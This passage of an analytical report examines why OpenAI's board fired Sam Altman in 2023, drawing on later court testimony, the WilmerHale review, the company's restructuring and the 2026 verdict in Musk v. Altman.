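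Ordinary control would probably have given Microsoft a board seat and spared it the surprise of that Friday. But it mainly serves investors. Gatti points out that executive pay and market pressure already push managers to serve shareholders, while nobody has found equally strong incentives for serving the public. OpenAI's founders had seen a similar problem in 2015. According to Platformer, they considered and rejected starting an ordinary venture-backed company because they did not want a single for-profit firm to control superintelligence.

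## What later reporting found

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, three of the four directors who removed Altman, have since explained the decision under oath in *Musk v. Altman*. In that lawsuit, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026, Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable mission. Testimony that lawyers could challenge is better evidence than the many accounts from November 2023 that relied on unnamed sources. But the witnesses were recalling events from about two years earlier, and some had money or a reputation at stake.

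### Why the directors acted

Toner had already given her reasons in an interview in May 2024. She said Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, and had given the directors "inaccurate information about the small number of formal safety processes" at the company. She also said two executives had complained to the board of psychological abuse by Altman and supplied screenshots as evidence that he lied and manipulated people.

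OpenAI had published its own findings two months earlier. A committee of the new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the directors, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers or partners. The firm also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.

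According to the summary, the board had the discretion to dismiss Altman, but his conduct "did not mandate removal". A board can have good reasons to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to, so this does not show that the directors lacked them. The summary includes no finding on whether Altman misled anyone. WilmerHale concluded that the directors' public statement accurately described their reasons, but this establishes only what they believed.

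OpenAI did not release a written report. In an April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz found that many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the new directors had received the details in oral briefings, but someone involved in the matter disputed this. Cassidy also writes for The New Yorker, but there is no text by him on the crisis to compare with this evidence.

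Much of the directors' evidence came from Sutskever. In a deposition on 1 October 2025, published online in extracts as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he described a 52-page memo he had written for the three independent directors. They had asked him for screenshots to support what he had been telling them. In the memo, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept the discussions secret from Altman because he feared Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear".

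Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it did not seem feasible while most of the board was obviously friendly with Altman. That changed when other directors left in 2023. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he testified at the trial that he had spent about a year collecting evidence. The board as a whole had not investigated for long, however, and he called its process "rushed" and blamed its inexperience, which fits WilmerHale's criticism.

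The other witnesses described similar behaviour. Toner testified that the directors acted because of "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than for any single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Murati complained that he told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). In his deposition, Sutskever gave the example of Altman telling him and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

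These accounts are not fully independent. Sutskever said that most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. He had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described, because it "didn't occur" to him. For instance, his memo repeated a claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after talking to Lightcap, and Sutskever never checked it with Lightcap. Where Murati's account matches the memo, the board may have received the same evidence twice.

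Murati's testimony about her own dealings with Altman is stronger evidence. She ran another AI company by 2026, but she had wanted him back in November 2023, so it is hard to dismiss her as a longtime opponent. Sutskever also had little financial reason to damage Altman, since he still owned part of OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees.

Altman rejected the witnesses' description of him in general terms, testifying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, had made a more specific challenge at the deposition, when she asked Sutskever which of the people named in the memo he had consulted. His answers cast doubt on how well the board had investigated the accusations, but they do not show that the accusations were false.

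### A dispute about trust and safety

One accusation concerned an internal board that reviewed the safety of new models. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a model to skip this review, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Sutskever's memo described what appears to be the same episode, involving GPT-4 Turbo and the views of Jason Kwon, a senior executive. McCauley also accused Altman of misleading people about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a review, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Had a Bad Day In Court*, a summary of a Business Insider report.

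None of this testimony shows that OpenAI released an unsafe model. Sutskever did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had thought he knew at the time, but his knowledge was second-hand. He told Eddy that the affair had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

If Murati's account is right, the episode concerned safety as well as honesty, because Altman's false statement to her about a colleague's opinion could have led OpenAI to release a model without the usual check. The directors could not test every model themselves and relied on executives to tell them which reviews had been done. They could therefore lose confidence in the company's safety procedures without believing that any particular product was dangerous.

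WilmerHale ruled out concerns about "product safety or security" as the cause of Altman's removal. That finding is compatible with Toner's complaint about safety processes, since directors could still have stopped believing what Altman said about safety reviews. Toner drew a similar distinction at the trial. According to Slashdot's summary, she said the board's main concerns were Altman's leadership and his relationships with investors, and the safety of ChatGPT was not the primary worry. Farrow and Marantz described a dossier of about 70 pages, compiled by Sutskever and others, alleging that Altman had misrepresented facts to executives and the board, particularly about safety.

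The later evidence therefore supports the trust explanation, but it also indicates that safety mattered more than Shear's 2023 denial suggested. There is less support for the idea, which Pistor and Reich had found plausible, that the directors were mainly resisting Altman's commercial plans.

Altman had reportedly tried to remove Toner from the board over her paper praising Anthropic. Sutskever testified in the deposition that he had also considered the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and that he had at one point supported her removal. Weeks later he voted with her to dismiss Altman, so the four directors were evidently not a settled faction with a shared view of OpenAI's rivals.

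### How Altman came back

The directors misjudged how staff would react to Altman's dismissal. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, wrote in March 2025 that Sutskever had expected OpenAI's employees to cheer. Sutskever corrected this in his deposition, saying he had expected them not to "feel strongly either way". WilmerHale found that the directors had thought the dismissal would ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

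Sutskever also confirmed one of the employees' most damaging allegations. After the firing, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with OpenAI's mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever thought her words had been even more direct than his summary. He could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he did not think OpenAI was in them.

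That disagreement explains Sutskever's change of sides better than money does. He testified at the trial that he had signed the employees' letter to try to save the company, and he said in the deposition that he had not been worried about losing his shares. Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* gives the value of his stake in May 2026, after OpenAI had grown enormously, so the figure is little evidence of his incentives in 2023. Still, his fear for the company came partly from Microsoft's job offer, which had made a mass departure realistic.

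On the weekend after Altman's firing, Toner told the board about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever did not know which company had approached the other first. He joined a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were enthusiastic but raised practical obstacles. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but the other directors were much more open to it, and Toner seemed the most supportive. The talks ended almost immediately.

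This is one participant's recollection, and he opposed the merger. If it is accurate, it weakens the claim that the board had no plan beyond the dismissal, though the merger plan emerged only on Saturday, after the dismissal. A merger could have given OpenAI new leaders, but it would not have stopped researchers from leaving for Microsoft and might have encouraged them to go.

Altman was better organised. Farrow and Marantz reported that he worked from his San Francisco home to plan his return with lawyers, former staff, the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky. Lehane encouraged him to use social media, and Chesky sent a journalist unfavourable information about the board. Altman repeatedly insisted that the directors who had voted against him resign. When he texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she answered,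 "Sam this is very bad."

In her 2024 interview, Toner suggested that nearly all the staff signed partly because many feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. That may be true of some signatories, but Toner was a former director whom they had forced out, so she was poorly placed to know how many. Employees could have signed out of loyalty, because of the share sale, or out of fear for the company or of Altman, and the signatures don't show which.

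Bloomberg reported during the crisis that investors had drawn up a list of candidates to replace the directors. The list reportedly included Bret Taylor, who was also the employees' choice. The people who wanted Altman back had at least helped to choose Taylor, who became chairman and, with Larry Summers, later oversaw the WilmerHale review of Altman's dismissal. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt either man's independence, but that he had been too far removed from the review to judge its integrity.

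### Who controls OpenAI now

Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo. OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, created a board committee on its mission and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline lets directors get information without going through the chief executive. But complaints about Altman had reached the old board without a hotline, and the directors had not checked them thoroughly.

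In May 2025 OpenAI abandoned a plan to separate its business from the nonprofit's control. That October it formed OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the new company, and Microsoft received 27 per cent.

Those percentages may have fallen since. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, with most of the money coming from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. If the valuation includes the new money and the round diluted every shareholder equally, the Foundation would own about 22 per cent and Microsoft about 23.

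A holding of that size would not normally control a company, so the Foundation's authority must rest on something other than the number of its shares. At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, granted that the Foundation was "nominally" in charge but argued that this meant little in practice. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that, in closing arguments, he said the Foundation had hired employees only a month before the trial and mainly made grants. Altman testified that OpenAI had built "this extremely large charity".

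Both descriptions can be accurate. On the assumptions above, the Foundation's shares would be worth roughly $190 billion on paper, far more than OpenAI ever raised in donations. That is a success if the charity's main job is to fund good works. If its job is to restrain the company, the better test is whether it could dismiss a chief executive and make the decision last. The old board had the legal power to do this and still failed. OpenAI's valuation has since risen about tenfold from the $86 billion of the 2023 share sale, so investors and employees have much more to lose from another attempt.

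McCauley testified that she joined the board in 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about its nonprofit structure, Piedmont Exedra reported. She resigned after Altman's return. Another witness, the former employee Rosie Campbell, questioned how much the mission required OpenAI to grow commercially. She accepted that commercial AI products needed huge computing power, but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". OpenAI's lawyers argued that the restructuring was necessary to compete with Google DeepMind. Their argument assumes that OpenAI has to be among the leading developers to serve its mission, which is much of what its critics dispute.

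### What the court decided

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years. In 2024 he sued for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and asked the court to remove Altman and direct money to the charity. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations had come without conditions. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Altman also attacked Musk's motives, testifying that Musk had sought a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla and had wanted control to pass to his children.

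The jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did not settle any of this, because it found on 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, that he had sued too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives the time limit as three years. The jurors never got beyond the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

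The verdict therefore leaves open whether OpenAI betrayed its mission and whether the directors were right to fire Altman, though the firing was never the legal question. Even a ruling for Musk would not have proved that Altman deceived the board, because a company can depart from its charitable purpose while its chief executive is candid about it.

California's attorney general, whose office oversees the state's charities, declined to join Musk's case in April 2025. That month, twelve former OpenAI employees asked the court to hear their view that the company had abandoned its nonprofit roots.

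The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reported that Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit and insisted that the only question was when Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity". Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult. DW reported that she regarded the missed deadline as a question of fact and said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer. Appeal courts are generally reluctant to overturn such findings.
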